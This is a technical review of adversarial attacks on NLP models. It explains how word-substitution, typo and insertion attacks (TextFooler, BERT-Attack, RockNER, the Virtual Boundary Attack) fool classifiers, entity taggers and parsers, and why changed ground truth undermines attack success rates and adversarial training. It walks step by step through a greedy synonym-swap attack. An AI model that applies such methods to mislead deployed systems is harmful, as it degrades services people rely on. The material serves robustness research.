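# Adversarial examples in natural language processing: why attacks and defences built for one task transfer poorly to others

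## What is an adversarial text, and which parts of an attack depend on the task?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, although people still know what the correct output is. The idea comes from computer vision, where researchers showed in 2013 that a tiny, well-chosen change to an image's pixels can make a neural network misclassify it. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, an explainer from TextAttack, an open-source library for such attacks, gives the example of a photograph of a pig that a classifier classifies as an airliner after a change no person can see.

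Any change to the characters of a text is visible, so attackers of language models settle for edits that look nearly the same, such as a typo, or mean nearly the same, such as a synonym. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) trace the first attack on neural networks for text to Robin Jia and Percy Liang's 2017 work on reading comprehension. Most later attacks target text classifiers instead, and they often work badly or make no sense on other tasks.

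This is largely because tasks produce different kinds of output. A classifier gives a whole text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. Natural language inference classifies pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). A tagger labels every word, for instance to mark the names of people and places. A parser returns a tree that shows which words depend on which. Tagging and parsing are called structured prediction because the parts of their output are linked. Many question-answering systems copy a span of text from a passage. Translation and summarisation systems are sequence-to-sequence models, which take in one text and write another instead of choosing from a fixed list.

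### The definition needs the correct output for the altered text

Let $f(x)$ be the output of the victim model, the model under attack, for an input $x$. Let $g(x)$ be the ground truth, meaning the output a competent human would give. Starting from a text that the model handles correctly, so that $f(x) = g(x)$, an altered text $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x') \neq g(x')$$

and if $x'$ also satisfies the attacker's constraints, such as staying close in meaning to $x$.

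Published definitions tend to leave out $g(x')$ because no one is available to label every altered text. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) requires only that the model's output changes, $f(x') \neq f(x)$, and that the similarity score between the two texts stays above a threshold. Zhang and colleagues compare the new output with the original label, and add in prose that the edit should not change the true class. Either shortcut works as long as $g(x') = g(x)$. If the edit changes the correct output, a fault this report calls changed ground truth, the shortcut counts a correct new answer as an error and misses the error of a model that keeps its old answer.

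To check how often edits change the correct label, Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and altered texts, with 100 altered texts per task. The labels agreed for 92% of film reviews but 85% of inference pairs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) ran a similar check on another attack in *BERT-ATTACK*, where human accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.85 on film reviews and from 0.90 to 0.70 on inference. The samples are small, and annotators disagree about unaltered texts too, but in both studies the edits changed the correct label more often for inference than for reviews. Jin and colleagues give an example of why. From "a kid with red hat is running" it follows that "a kid is running". If the second sentence becomes "a girl is running", the correct label becomes neutral. Such a swap would hardly ever turn a review from positive to negative.

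Requiring an adversarial edit to preserve meaning is both too weak and too strong. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The requirement would also rule out edits that expose real errors. In their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) discuss an attack on an English-to-German translator that changes "Save me it's over 100°F" to "102°F", after which the German output contains 22°C. The edit changes the meaning, but the translation is still clearly wrong.

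### Four components of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, the paper behind the library, took published attacks apart into four components:

- The goal function determines, from the victim's output, whether the attack has succeeded.
- Constraints rule out altered texts that stray too far from the original, for example by way of a grammar checker or a cap on the number of changed words.
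- The transformation proposes edits, such as synonyms or swapped letters.
- The search method picks which edits to try and in what order, usually by querying the victim.

The goal function depends on the task. Against a classifier, the attacker wants any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Neither goal applies to a translation model, where the attacker might instead want a translation that shares no words with the model's original translation, or one with a low BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference translation. Roth and colleagues found no standard goals for attacks on sequence-to-sequence models. Of the 16 attacks that the TextAttack paper breaks down into components, 13 have a goal function for classification, including natural language inference.

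Constraints also depend on the task, but this is easier to miss because a constraint such as a sentence-similarity threshold looks neutral between tasks. The threshold is a proxy for an unchanged ground truth, and how good a proxy it is varies with the task, as the example of the running child showed. Some attackers adjust for this by hand. Li and colleagues, for example, filter out antonyms when they attack sentiment classifiers but describe no such filter for their other tasks.

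Of the parts of an attack, transformations transfer best between tasks. A typo generator, for example, works on any text. But a source of synonyms can also supply words that are not synonyms. Many attacks look for substitutes among words with similar embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a model uses to represent words. Roth and colleagues point out that these include antonyms, such as "fast" and "slow", and related words with different meanings, such as "English" and "Australian". Researchers have reduced the problem by retraining embeddings to push such pairs apart.

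The search method also depends on the task, because it needs a score that shows whether an edit has brought the attacker closer to the goal. With a classifier, the attacker can use the probability of the correct label. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes cases where this fails even within classification. Some classifiers give a text several labels at once, and a large language model asked to choose from a list may answer with a word that is not on it. In these cases, an attack that edits words until the single top label changes has no clear point at which to stop.

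According to the TextAttack paper, a researcher who wants to use TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, on a translation model need only write a goal function for translation and can keep the other three components. The library contains a similar attack, a version of Seq2Sick that uses the same kind of synonym swap and the same search as TextFooler, with non-overlapping output as its goal. However, the library lists none of TextFooler's constraints on meaning for this version. Reusing components in this way also means running a new search against the new victim model, so it gives no reason to think that a text altered to mislead a sentiment classifier will also mislead a translation model.

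### A greedy attack, step by step

TextFooler changes one word at a time and never goes back on a change, which is what makes it greedy. Take the sentence "Maria praised the quick service in Boston" and a sentiment classifier that labels it positive with probability 0.94. (All probabilities in this walk-through are invented.)

The attacker first finds out which words matter, by deleting each in turn and querying the classifier again. The importance of a word $w$ is the fall in the probability of the correct label:

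$$I(w) = P(\text{positive} \mid x) - P(\text{positive} \mid x \text{ without } w)$$

If deleting a word flips the label, the word's importance also includes the rise in the new label's probability. Without "praised", the original label's probability is 0.55, so the word's importance is 0.39. The importance is 0.24 for "quick", 0.04 for "service", 0.01 for "Boston" and zero for "Maria". The attacker discards "the" and "in" because replacing such words would break the grammar.

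TextFooler next looks for replacements, starting with "praised". It collects up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space tuned for synonyms. A part-of-speech filter removes "praiseworthy", which is not a verb. A sentence encoder, which turns each sentence into a vector, removes "worshipped" because the new sentence lies too far from the original. The attacker tries the three remaining candidates on the classifier. "Applauded" gives a positive probability of 0.85, "lauded" 0.80 and "commended" 0.66, so none brings it below 0.5. The attacker keeps "commended", which lowers the probability most, and moves on to "quick". Here "fast" gives 0.58, "speedy" 0.46 and "prompt" 0.41. The last two flip the label to negative, and the attacker takes the one whose sentence is closer in meaning to the original, say "speedy".

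The result is "Maria commended the speedy service in Boston", which the classifier labels negative but any reader would call positive. The attack took 14 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and six for the candidates.

Jin and colleagues cut the accuracy of a Yelp review classifier from 97.0% to 6.6% by replacing about 14% of the words in the reviews. The classifier was based on BERT, then a leading pretrained language model. The attack relies heavily on the ranking step. On short film reviews, it reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.5%, but only to 68.3% when Jin and colleagues picked the same share of words at random.

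BERT-Attack, the method of Li and colleagues, keeps this scheme but changes two parts. It measures a word's importance by replacing the word with a blank instead of deleting it, and it takes candidate substitutes from BERT's predictions of which words fit the context, so they tend to read more naturally. Because a word can fit the context and still mean the opposite of the original, the method also filters out antonyms. On Yelp, it cut the model's accuracy to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, with 273 queries per review. In the same comparison, TextFooler changed 12.8% of the words and made 743 queries per review. Greedy substitution is still in use, and *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for models of Bangla, includes TextFooler as a standard baseline.

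### What the attacker can see, and how success is counted

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one in which the attacker knows little or nothing about it but can submit inputs and receive outputs. In work on text, the distinction usually depends on access to the model's parameters. An attacker who has them can compute a gradient to estimate how much each possible swap would raise the model's loss (its measure of error), and so rank all the swaps after a single pass through the model. HotFlip, an early attack on characters and words, works this way.

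Black-box attackers also differ in how much of the model's output they can see. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) separates attacks that use confidence scores from those that see only the final decision. TextFooler needs the scores. With decision-only access, the walk-through above would fail at its first step, because deleting "praised" leaves the label positive and the attacker cannot see that the probability fell from 0.94 to 0.55. Attackers face much the same problem with a translation service that returns only a translation.

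An attacker can get around this by training or borrowing a substitute model that they can inspect freely. Wang and colleagues collect a victim model's outputs for 50 texts, group the outputs into a few clusters, train a substitute to predict the cluster, and use the substitute to search for edits. They report success rates of up to 50.81% with one query to the victim per text, on victim models whose set of possible outputs is not fixed.

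Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack meets its own goal function. TextAttack's explainer gives an example with 200 film reviews. The classifier gets 43 wrong before any attack, and the attack skips those. It changes the classifier's prediction on 128 of the other 157, a success rate of 81.5%. The classifier is still right about 29 of the 200 reviews, so its accuracy under attack is 14.5%.

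The success rate is calculated without checking whether the altered texts still have their original true labels, and it can change greatly with the choice of constraints. When Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's edits preserved meaning, the average answer was close to "not sure". They then added a grammar checker and raised the similarity thresholds until people on average agreed, or nearly agreed, that the edits preserved meaning. On five datasets, the success rate dropped from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%. The stricter constraints presumably reject some valid edits too, so the lower figures are not the true rate either. But a success rate means little unless the constraints are known. TextFooler had looked stronger than an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm to search for edits. When Morris and colleagues gave both the same constraints, the genetic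 search succeeded more often, 95.0% to 91.1%, but needed about forty times as many queries.

### One sentence, three edits, four tasks

Whether an edit to the sentence about Maria keeps the ground truth depends on the task. Given the original sentence, a sentiment classifier should return "positive". An entity tagger should mark "Maria" as a person and "Boston" as a place. A translator into German might write "Maria lobte den schnellen Service in Boston". A question-answering model asked "Where was the service?" should answer "Boston". The table shows the result for each edit.

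| Edit | Sentiment | Entity tagging | Translation | "Where was the service?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Boston" to "Bostn" | kept | kept | kept | kept, if the scorer accepts both spellings |
| "quick" to "fast" | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| "Boston" to "Austin" | kept | kept | changed: must name Austin | changed: "Austin" |

The typo leaves the ground truth almost unchanged. A human reader still sees a place name, and a good translator would correct it without comment. In question answering, however, a model that copies its answer from the passage will now return "Bostn", which exact-match scoring against "Boston" will count as wrong. Synonym attacks are designed to make edits such as replacing "quick" with "fast", and the German word "schnell" covers both.

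Replacing "Boston" with "Austin" changes the correct output for some tasks but not others. A sentiment classifier that flips to negative because of the city has made a mistake, and so has a tagger that no longer marks a place. The translator and the question-answering model, however, should change their outputs. A goal function that checks only for a different output would count those correct changes as successful attacks, and would miss the error if a model kept answering "Boston". The swap can still test these tasks if the attacker checks for the new correct answer. A part-of-speech filter would not reject the swap, since both words are proper nouns.

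Tagging is little affected in this table because the edit replaced one city with another. Replacing "Boston" with "town" would preserve the sentiment but remove the place name and its tag. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models* (2020) identifies this sensitivity of the output to small edits as the biggest challenge in attacking taggers and parsers.

### An early attempt at one definition for all tasks

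Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, tried to do without the ground truth. They wanted a definition that would fit classification and text generation alike, and borrowed one from control theory, where engineers ask how strongly a system amplifies a disturbance. Leaving out the step that turns texts into vectors, the gain of an altered text is

$$\beta = \frac{D_{out}(f(x), f(x'))}{D_{in}(x, x')}$$

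that is, the distance between the two outputs divided by the distance between the two inputs. To judge whether a gain is unusual, they compute the same ratio for pairs of ordinary, unaltered texts. For a summarisation model the average was about 2.2 on ordinary pairs and 135 under attack. For a sentiment classifier it rose from 0.85 to 13.75, although the uncertainty around the second figure was so wide that it included zero.

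An advantage of the ratio is that an attacker who rewrites half the input to change the output gets a low score. Henderson and colleagues concede that a high gain does not by itself indicate a mistake, and changing "Boston" to "Austin" shows why. The edit is small if the input distance counts changed words. If the output distance is 1 for a different answer and 0 for the same one, a model that correctly switches to "Austin" gets the largest gain possible for a one-word edit, while a model that wrongly stays with "Boston" gets zero. The ratio therefore still depends on the task, because the distances have to suit it.

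### The label inside adversarial training

The main defence against attacks of this kind, adversarial training, inherits the same problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

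Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ and $y$ are an input and its label from the training data $\mathcal{D}$, $L$ is the loss, and $S$ is the set of perturbations $\delta$ that the attacker may use. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches $S$ for the perturbation that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the average loss low under these worst-case perturbations.

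Mądry and colleagues worked with images and allowed each pixel to change by at most a small fixed amount. The formula has to be adapted for text because a word is not a number that can be changed slightly. Researchers either let $S$ be a set of word swaps or add $\delta$ to the embeddings.

The formula keeps the label $y$ fixed throughout the inner search, which assumes that no change in $S$ alters the ground truth. That is reasonable for pixel changes too small for a person to notice, but for word swaps it depends on the task. A version without the assumption would use $g(x')$ in place of $y$. NIST's description of adversarial training specifies that the altered examples are added "with their correct labels", but in practice people copy the old labels, as Jin and colleagues did when they retrained BERT on TextFooler's output. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that whenever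 a perturbation shifts the true distribution of labels and the assigned labels stay the same, the training set contains wrong labels. For example, if $S$ allows "Boston" to be replaced with "Austin", a sentiment classifier correctly learns to ignore the name of the city, but a question-answering model trained on the same swap learns to answer "Boston" when the passage says "Austin".

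## Why do attacks written for sentence classification fail on taggers and parsers?

With a little adapting, an attack written for film reviews will run against an entity tagger and report many successes, but in some of them the tagger's answer is correct. *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference* (Yang, Wu and Zhao, 2023) gives the example of "Ceremony for the 2000 Sydney Paralympics", where a tagger should mark "Sydney" as a geopolitical entity, the class for countries, cities and states. An attack from the TextAttack library changed the phrase to "Tournament for the 2000 soccer Paralympics". The new phrase contains no city, so a tagger that leaves "soccer" unmarked is right, but an attack that compares the new tags with the old ones counts an error.

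Yang and colleagues call this change in the ground truth "label shift". In their first example, an entity disappears. An entity can also appear, as when an attack on a Chinese sentence about world peace replaced "world" with "WTO", which a tagger should mark as an organisation. Editing one word can also change the correct tag of another. *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition* (Chen, Neves and Solorio, 2023) describes a sentence in which the word "rackets" shows that "Wilson" is a company. If "rackets" is replaced with "guidance", "Wilson" becomes a person, although the name itself is unchanged.

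A review full of praise stays positive if one word is changed, but a tagged sentence has a tag for every word. In the English part of OntoNotes, a standard dataset for entity tagging, sentences with entities average about 24 words. If an edit changes the correct tag of any word, the original tags are no longer all correct for the edited sentence.

Greedy attacks make this worse because they start with the words the model relies on most. For a tagger, these are often the name itself or a word beside it, which human readers also use to work out the right tag. Chen and colleagues built an attack that replaces informative context words and leaves the entities unchanged. Replacing five words per sentence lowered a BERT tagger's F1 score by about 10 to 20%. (F1 combines the share of true entities that the tagger finds with the share of its finds that are correct.) The replacements came either from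 a dictionary of synonyms or from a language model's guesses at a hidden word. The guesses lowered F1 much more, but they can also more easily change the correct tags. Chen and colleagues measured the similarity of the texts and the loss of F1, but neither measure distinguishes tagger errors from changes in the correct tags.

The usual constraints offer little protection because they were designed to preserve the meaning of the whole sentence. Attacks on classifiers still regularly replace names. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports that all the methods it compared replaced proper nouns and abbreviations, and suggests entity recognition as a remedy. Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues make a similar criticism of tagging attacks in *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, saying that existing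 techniques often produce texts that are not equivalent in meaning to the originals.

### Porting an attack to a tagger

Simoncini and Spanakis (2021), in *SeqAttack*, did the porting systematically. They extended TextAttack to taggers and ran several classification attacks through it. Their first job was to write a new goal function, because a tagger has no single probability for an attacker to push down. Entity taggers commonly use a scheme in which the first word of an entity gets a tag beginning with B, the following words of the entity get a tag beginning with I, and all other words get O. The new goal function averages a score $s_i$ over the entity words of the sentence:

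$$\text{score}(x') = \frac{1}{n_{\text{entity}}} \sum_i s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is 0 for a word whose true tag is O. For an entity word, it is $1 - p_i$ if the tagger still gets the tag right, where $p_i$ is the probability of the correct tag, and 1 if the tagger gets it wrong. This rewards the search for lowering $p_i$ even before any tag changes. A stricter version gives no reward when the tagger only confuses the B and I tags of the same class.

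Only words inside entities are scored, so an attacker gains nothing by creating a new entity. This removes the "WTO" problem from the count. To deal with the "Sydney" problem, Simoncini and Spanakis stopped their version of BERT-Attack from replacing entity words or introducing names. They put the same limits on CLARE, a 2021 attack that masks a word or opens a gap and lets a language model fill it.

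DeepWordBug, an attack that introduces typos, shows how much the ban on editing entities matters. When allowed five character edits anywhere in the sentence, it misled a BERT tagger on 78% of 256 news sentences. When it could not edit entities, the rate fell to 27%. Under the same ban, BERT-Attack reached 44% and CLARE 37%.

Part of the drop from 78% to 27% comes from real errors rather than invalid examples. "Bostn" is still recognisably a place, so a tagger that misses it has made a mistake. A ban on editing entities excludes such errors along with the bad edits. It also still allows some bad edits, such as replacing "rackets" with "guidance", because "rackets" is not an entity word. When an attack inserts a word, Simoncini and Spanakis label it O. In the paraphrases they tested, they also gave O to every word that was not an entity in the original. These are sensible guesses at the correct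 labels, but nobody has checked them sentence by sentence.

### Swapping an entity for another of the same type

To test how a tagger handles names, an attacker has to change them. The attacker can keep the original tags correct by replacing each entity only with another of the same type, such as a place with a place. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021) use this rule in *RockNER*, an attack on entity taggers. They link each entity to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, look up its fine-grained class and draw a replacement from that class. For example, "Bari" can replace "Beijing" because both are classed as "big city". For people, they combine first, middle and last names at random. A second stage replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the surrounding text with BERT's lower-ranked guesses.

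A tagger built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had an F1 score of 92.4 on the original OntoNotes test set. Swapping the entities lowered its score to 63.4, altering the context lowered it to 87.2, and doing both lowered it to 58.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that taggers tend to memorise names instead of inferring from context what a word must be. However, the swapped-in names were harder than randomly chosen place names would have been, because they came from a dictionary that kept only names existing taggers got wrong when given the name alone.

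*Breaking BERT* (Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij, 2021) uses a coarser version of the constraint. Its entity attack draws up to 50 replacements of the same entity type from the dataset, discards any that make the sentence too different from the original according to a sentence encoder, and succeeds if any of the rest receives a wrong tag. Its context attack adapts TextFooler to replace only words outside entities. It builds a separate altered sentence for each entity because the tags of different entities may depend on different words.

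| Dataset | Entity attack: success | Context attack: whole entity wrong | Context attack: part of entity wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (news) | 97.5% | 36.3% | 51.0% |
| W-NUT 2017 (online discussion) | 89.5% | 42.2% | 51.6% |
| NCBI (diseases) | 99.2% | 20.2% | 29.3% |
| BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals) | 99.4% | 38.8% | 45.9% |

The entity attack succeeds so often partly because the attacker gets up to 50 tries per entity. Some of the errors still seem real. For example, replacing "New York" with "NEW YORK" fooled the taggers trained on news. On the two general datasets, more than three quarters of the successful context attacks needed to change only one word.

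Replacing an entity with another of the same type can make a sentence false. Dirkson and colleagues accept edits such as "Tokyo is the capital of China", which is false but still ends in the name of a country, so the original tags are still correct. How narrow the types are also matters. Under the single type "location", the attack once replaced "U.S." with "Tavildara", a village in Tajikistan. The tag is still right, but the sentence is about a government and now names a village, which makes a tagger's error more excusable. RockNER's narrower classes should rule out most swaps like this.

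Dirkson and colleagues' context attack relies on synonyms, some of which they found to be poor, such as "paddled" for "surfed" in "surfed the Internet". They had two annotators rate grammar out of five. On the news data, the attack lowered one annotator's average from 3.51 to 3.05 and the other's from 4.34 to 3.68. Those ratings don't show whether the tags were still correct. Checking that by hand is laborious but feasible. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) describes such a check for a classification task, in which a language model rewrites claims using persuasion techniques. Annotators judged 690 rewritten claims, and the researchers kept only the fifteen techniques that preserved the true label in more than 80% of cases. Across those fifteen, the label was preserved 90.2% of the time.

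### The Virtual Boundary Attack

Yang and colleagues instead leave every original word in place and insert a single new one. They based their attack on the observation that taggers rely heavily on an entity's boundaries, its first and last words. When they hid a boundary word of an English entity from a RoBERTa tagger, the probability of the correct type fell by almost half. Hiding the inner words had much less effect.

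Take an invented sentence, "Reporters waited outside while Paul Fischer answered questions from several angry shareholders". The attack goes as follows:

1. Predict. The attacker runs the tagger on the sentence and notes the entities it finds, here "Paul Fischer".
2. Mark safety areas. The attacker may not insert anything inside an entity or within a safety distance of one, which Yang and colleagues set at two words. An insertion there could break up the entity or join it to form a new one.
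3. Insert a boundary word. The attacker takes "Paul" or "Fischer" and tries it at each permitted position, for example between "angry" and "shareholders".
4. Test. The attack succeeds if the tagger fails either of two criteria.

Under the first criterion, the attacker compares the sentence's tags before and after the insertion, leaving out the inserted word and two words on either side of it. The tagger fails if, for example, inserting a stray "Fischer" later in the sentence stops it from marking "Paul Fischer" as a person. Under the second criterion, the attacker replaces the original entity with a mask and checks whether the tag of the stray "Fischer" changes. Yang and colleagues argue that it should not, since the two are unrelated, and that the check needs no ground truth because it tests only for consistency.

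Their claim that this design "perfectly" avoids label shift is too strong. The first criterion is fairly sound, because if the insertion leaves the correct tags unchanged, a changed prediction means the tagger was wrong either before or after the insertion. But the attack takes its starting tags from the tagger rather than from human annotation, so some of the changes may be corrections.

The second criterion is weaker. It compares the altered sentence with a masked version that nobody would submit to the tagger, and the tagger's mistake may be on the masked version. It also assumes that the meaning of the inserted word never depends on the entity elsewhere in the sentence. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, "South" is inserted into a sentence that mentions South Korea. The tagger marks the inserted word as a place, but not when "South Korea" is masked. A person who has just read about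 South Korea may well take "South" to mean the country, so using that context is not obviously a fault.

Entities triggered the second criterion more often than the first on all four datasets. With a RoBERTa-large tagger on English OntoNotes, 17.1% of entities triggered the first and 52.6% the second.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran their own versions of RockNER and CLARE against the same tagger. The table shows the percentage of sentences on which each attack succeeded.

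| Dataset | RockNER | CLARE | Virtual Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNUT 2017 (English) | 64.3 | 55.5 | 67.1 |
| OntoNotes (English) | 17.1 | 55.0 | 70.0 |
| MSRA (Chinese) | 53.6 | 56.4 | 91.7 |
| OntoNotes (Chinese) | 72.2 | 40.7 | 86.9 |

For RockNER and CLARE, any change in the predicted tag sequence counted as a success, so even a tagger that correctly leaves "soccer" untagged counts as fooled. As Yang and colleagues point out, this makes the success rates in the first two columns too high. The inflation is probably worse for CLARE, which was designed for classification, than for RockNER, which replaces entities with others of the same class. The third column uses different criteria, which have their own problems, so the differences between the attacks are hard to interpret.

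RockNER succeeds on only 17.1% of English OntoNotes sentences here, which looks too low. Lin and colleagues' own swaps cut the F1 score of a similar tagger on the same data by about a third. The measures differ, but a loss of that size should mean changed tags in far more than a sixth of the sentences. Perhaps the reproduced attack was milder than the original.

The new attack changes exactly one word and ran more than 90 times as fast as CLARE on every dataset. Yang and colleagues describe its output as natural because the altered texts score about 98 out of 100 for similarity to the originals. Most readers would notice a stray surname in the middle of a sentence, but it barely changes such a score.

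Training on the altered sentences raises the labelling problem again. Yang and colleagues tagged the inserted word O, kept the original tags for the other words, and retrained a BERT tagger on a mix of the original and altered sentences. On English OntoNotes, the attack's success rate fell from 73.2% to 68.6%, but the tagger's F1 on ordinary text fell from 89.2 to 75.4. On the Chinese data, the success rate fell from 85.5% to 77.7%, and F1 fell by less than a point. The English loss may come from the labels, since the retrained tagger has seen thousands of copies of real names marked as non-names. Hiding boundary words at random 30% of the time during training worked better in English, reducing the success rate to 63.7% and F1 only to 88.8. The same setting made the Chinese tagger slightly easier to attack.

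### Parsing, and why gradient steps stall

The edits that are safe for a parser are different again. A dependency parser attaches each word to its head, the word it depends on. Replacing "Sydney" with "soccer" makes the original tags wrong but leaves the tree unchanged, because both words modify "Paralympics". Changing the punctuation can make a parser produce the wrong tree, even though any reader would still see the same structure. *Nightmare at test time* (2018) tested five dependency parsers with such changes and found that the neural ones tended to be more sensitive.

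Replacing a verb can change a sentence's whole parse tree. Wenjuan Han and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, use this to explain why the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack from computer vision, fails on parsers. The method computes how the model's loss depends on each input number and moves every number slightly in the direction that raises the loss. For text, the attacker shifts the word embeddings and then replaces a word with the real word closest to its shifted vector. The loss at each step is $-\log P(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct tree for the sentence $x$, so the attacker has to know the correct tree at each step.

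A gradient attack on a parser needs a correct parse tree to compute the loss, and the attacker has one only for the original sentence. Suppose that sentence is "I am a writer". In the usual annotation scheme, "writer" is the head of the sentence and "am" depends on it. One step turns the sentence into "I fires a writer", which is ungrammatical. Even if the attacker repairs it to "I fire a writer", the verb is now the head and "writer" is its object. A second step needs the loss on this new sentence, which has no annotated tree. If the attacker keeps using the old tree, the attack pushes the parser away from an analysis that is no longer correct. Han and colleagues therefore limit their gradient baseline to one step. With a sentiment classifier, the attacker can reuse the label "positive" at every step, and it will seldom be wrong.

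Attacks can avoid this problem by allowing only edits that preserve the parse tree. In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Neural Network-based Dependency Parsing Models*, Zheng, Zeng and colleagues attacked parsers by substituting words that BERT proposed. In *A Closer Look into the Robustness of Neural Dependency Parsers*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2021) used stricter constraints. They ranked words by how much the parser's accuracy dropped when each was replaced with an "unknown" marker. They then collected candidate substitutes from four sources and applied four filters: part of speech, similarity of word embeddings, a grammar checker, and perplexity (a language model's measure of how unexpected a text is). They never replaced pronouns, articles, conjunctions, numbers or punctuation.

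Three annotators judged 100 of the altered sentences, and by majority vote 85% had kept their structure, compared with the 75% that Zheng and colleagues had reported. The success rate was lower, however, at 44% instead of 51%. Wang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% with only the part-of-speech filter switched on, and each added filter lowered it. TextFooler's success rate had also fallen under stricter constraints. Even at 44%, some of the successes must come from sentences whose tree has changed.

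Some of the remaining successful attacks rely on words that were absent from the parser's training data. When Wang and colleagues excluded these words as substitutes, the attack's success rate fell from 55.3% of sentences to 45.5%, on a slightly different measure that also requires the parser to name the type of each link.

### Two reference parsers in place of the ground truth

Han and colleagues let the tree change and estimate the new one. Besides the victim, parser A, they run two other parsers, B and C, on the altered sentence. If B and C agree with each other and differ from A, then A is probably wrong. As a score for an altered sentence $\hat{x}$ they use

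$$s_p(\hat{x}) = -f(y^A, y^B) - f(y^A, y^C) + f(y^B, y^C)$$

where $y^A$, $y^B$ and $y^C$ are the trees from the three parsers. Han and colleagues describe $f$ as evaluating the difference between two trees, but the signs work only if a higher $f$ means more agreement. Let $f$ be the share of words that two parsers attach to the same head. On an easy sentence all three agree, and the score is $-1 - 1 + 1 = -1$. If A then agrees with each of the others on only 60% of the words, while B and C still agree completely, the score rises to $-0.6 - 0.6 + 1 = -0.2$.

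A weakness of the score is that an attacker can raise it by confusing all three parsers. If a sentence is so garbled that any two of them agree on only 40% of the words, the score is $-0.4 - 0.4 + 0.4 = -0.4$. This is well above the score of the easy sentence, though there is no reason to think that A is more mistaken than B or C.

Two further terms work against this. The full reward is

$$s(x, \hat{x}) = \alpha\, s_p(\hat{x}) + \beta\, s_f(\hat{x}) + \gamma\, s_m(x, \hat{x})$$

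where $s_f$ is the negative of the perplexity and $s_m$ is BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. For parsing, Han and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 100$. With these weights fluency counts for little: the gain of 0.6 from garbling the easy sentence would outweigh a rise of almost 600 in perplexity. A fall of only 0.006 in BERTScore would cancel the same gain, so the term for meaning does most of the restraining.

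The attacker in this scheme is a sequence-to-sequence model. Han and colleagues first train it to restore sentences with missing words, so that it learns to stay close to its input, and then train it by reinforcement learning to write sentences that receive a high reward. Training requires the victim model's outputs but not its parameters. Once trained, the attacker rewrites a sentence in one pass without querying the victim again. It can change the length and structure of the sentence, which word-swapping attacks cannot do.

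In their main test, Han and colleagues attacked the Deep Biaffine parser, then among the best, and used two parsers of other designs as references. They discarded sentences on which the references disagreed and counted each remaining sentence as a success if Deep Biaffine's tree differed from the references' tree. Trained annotators also checked samples of 50 sentences for errors. They repeated the procedure in a second experiment on part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. The table shows the share of sentences with at least one error.

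| | Automatic count | Human count |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing, unaltered sentences | 40.7% | not reported |
| Parsing, one gradient step | 67.4% | 64% |
| Parsing, trained generator | 89.0% | 72% |
| Tagging, unaltered sentences | 45.7% | not reported |
| Tagging, one gradient step | 71.6% | 16% |
| Tagging, trained generator | 89.0% | 52% |

The automatic measure flags 40.7% of sentences even when they are unaltered. Some of these are genuine mistakes by the victim model and others are mistakes that the references share, but no attack caused either kind. For parsing, the generator therefore adds about 48 points to this baseline. Without a human count for unaltered sentences, it is harder to tell how much of the 72% the attack caused.

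Error rates per word are more informative. The victim parser normally attaches about 4.6% of words to the wrong head, and annotators found that it attached 18.3% wrongly in the generated sentences. So the attack causes errors, but its effect is smaller than one would infer from the 89% figure.

For tagging, the automatic count is unreliable. It puts the gradient baseline at 71.6%, but people found errors in only 16% of the sentences. The generator does better by human count. In one example, it rewrote "Stocks kept falling" as the slightly odd "But stocks went falling", and the tagger clearly erred by labelling "But" a proper noun. In the parsing experiment, annotators rated the fluency of the generator's output at 3.84 out of 5, compared with 4.64 for the original sentences.

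The references also supply the labels for retraining. Han and colleagues collected 2,000 generated sentences on which B and C agreed and A differed, took the agreed tree as correct, and retrained A with these sentences added. Parsing accuracy on ordinary text rose from 95.42 to 95.63. Adding 2,000 unaltered newspaper sentences instead, labelled by agreement between B and C, raised accuracy to 95.51, so perhaps two fifths of the small gain came from having more data. The advantage of the generated sentences was statistically significant over five repeated runs. A part-of-speech tagger retrained on 1,000 examples improved from 97.55 to 97.68.

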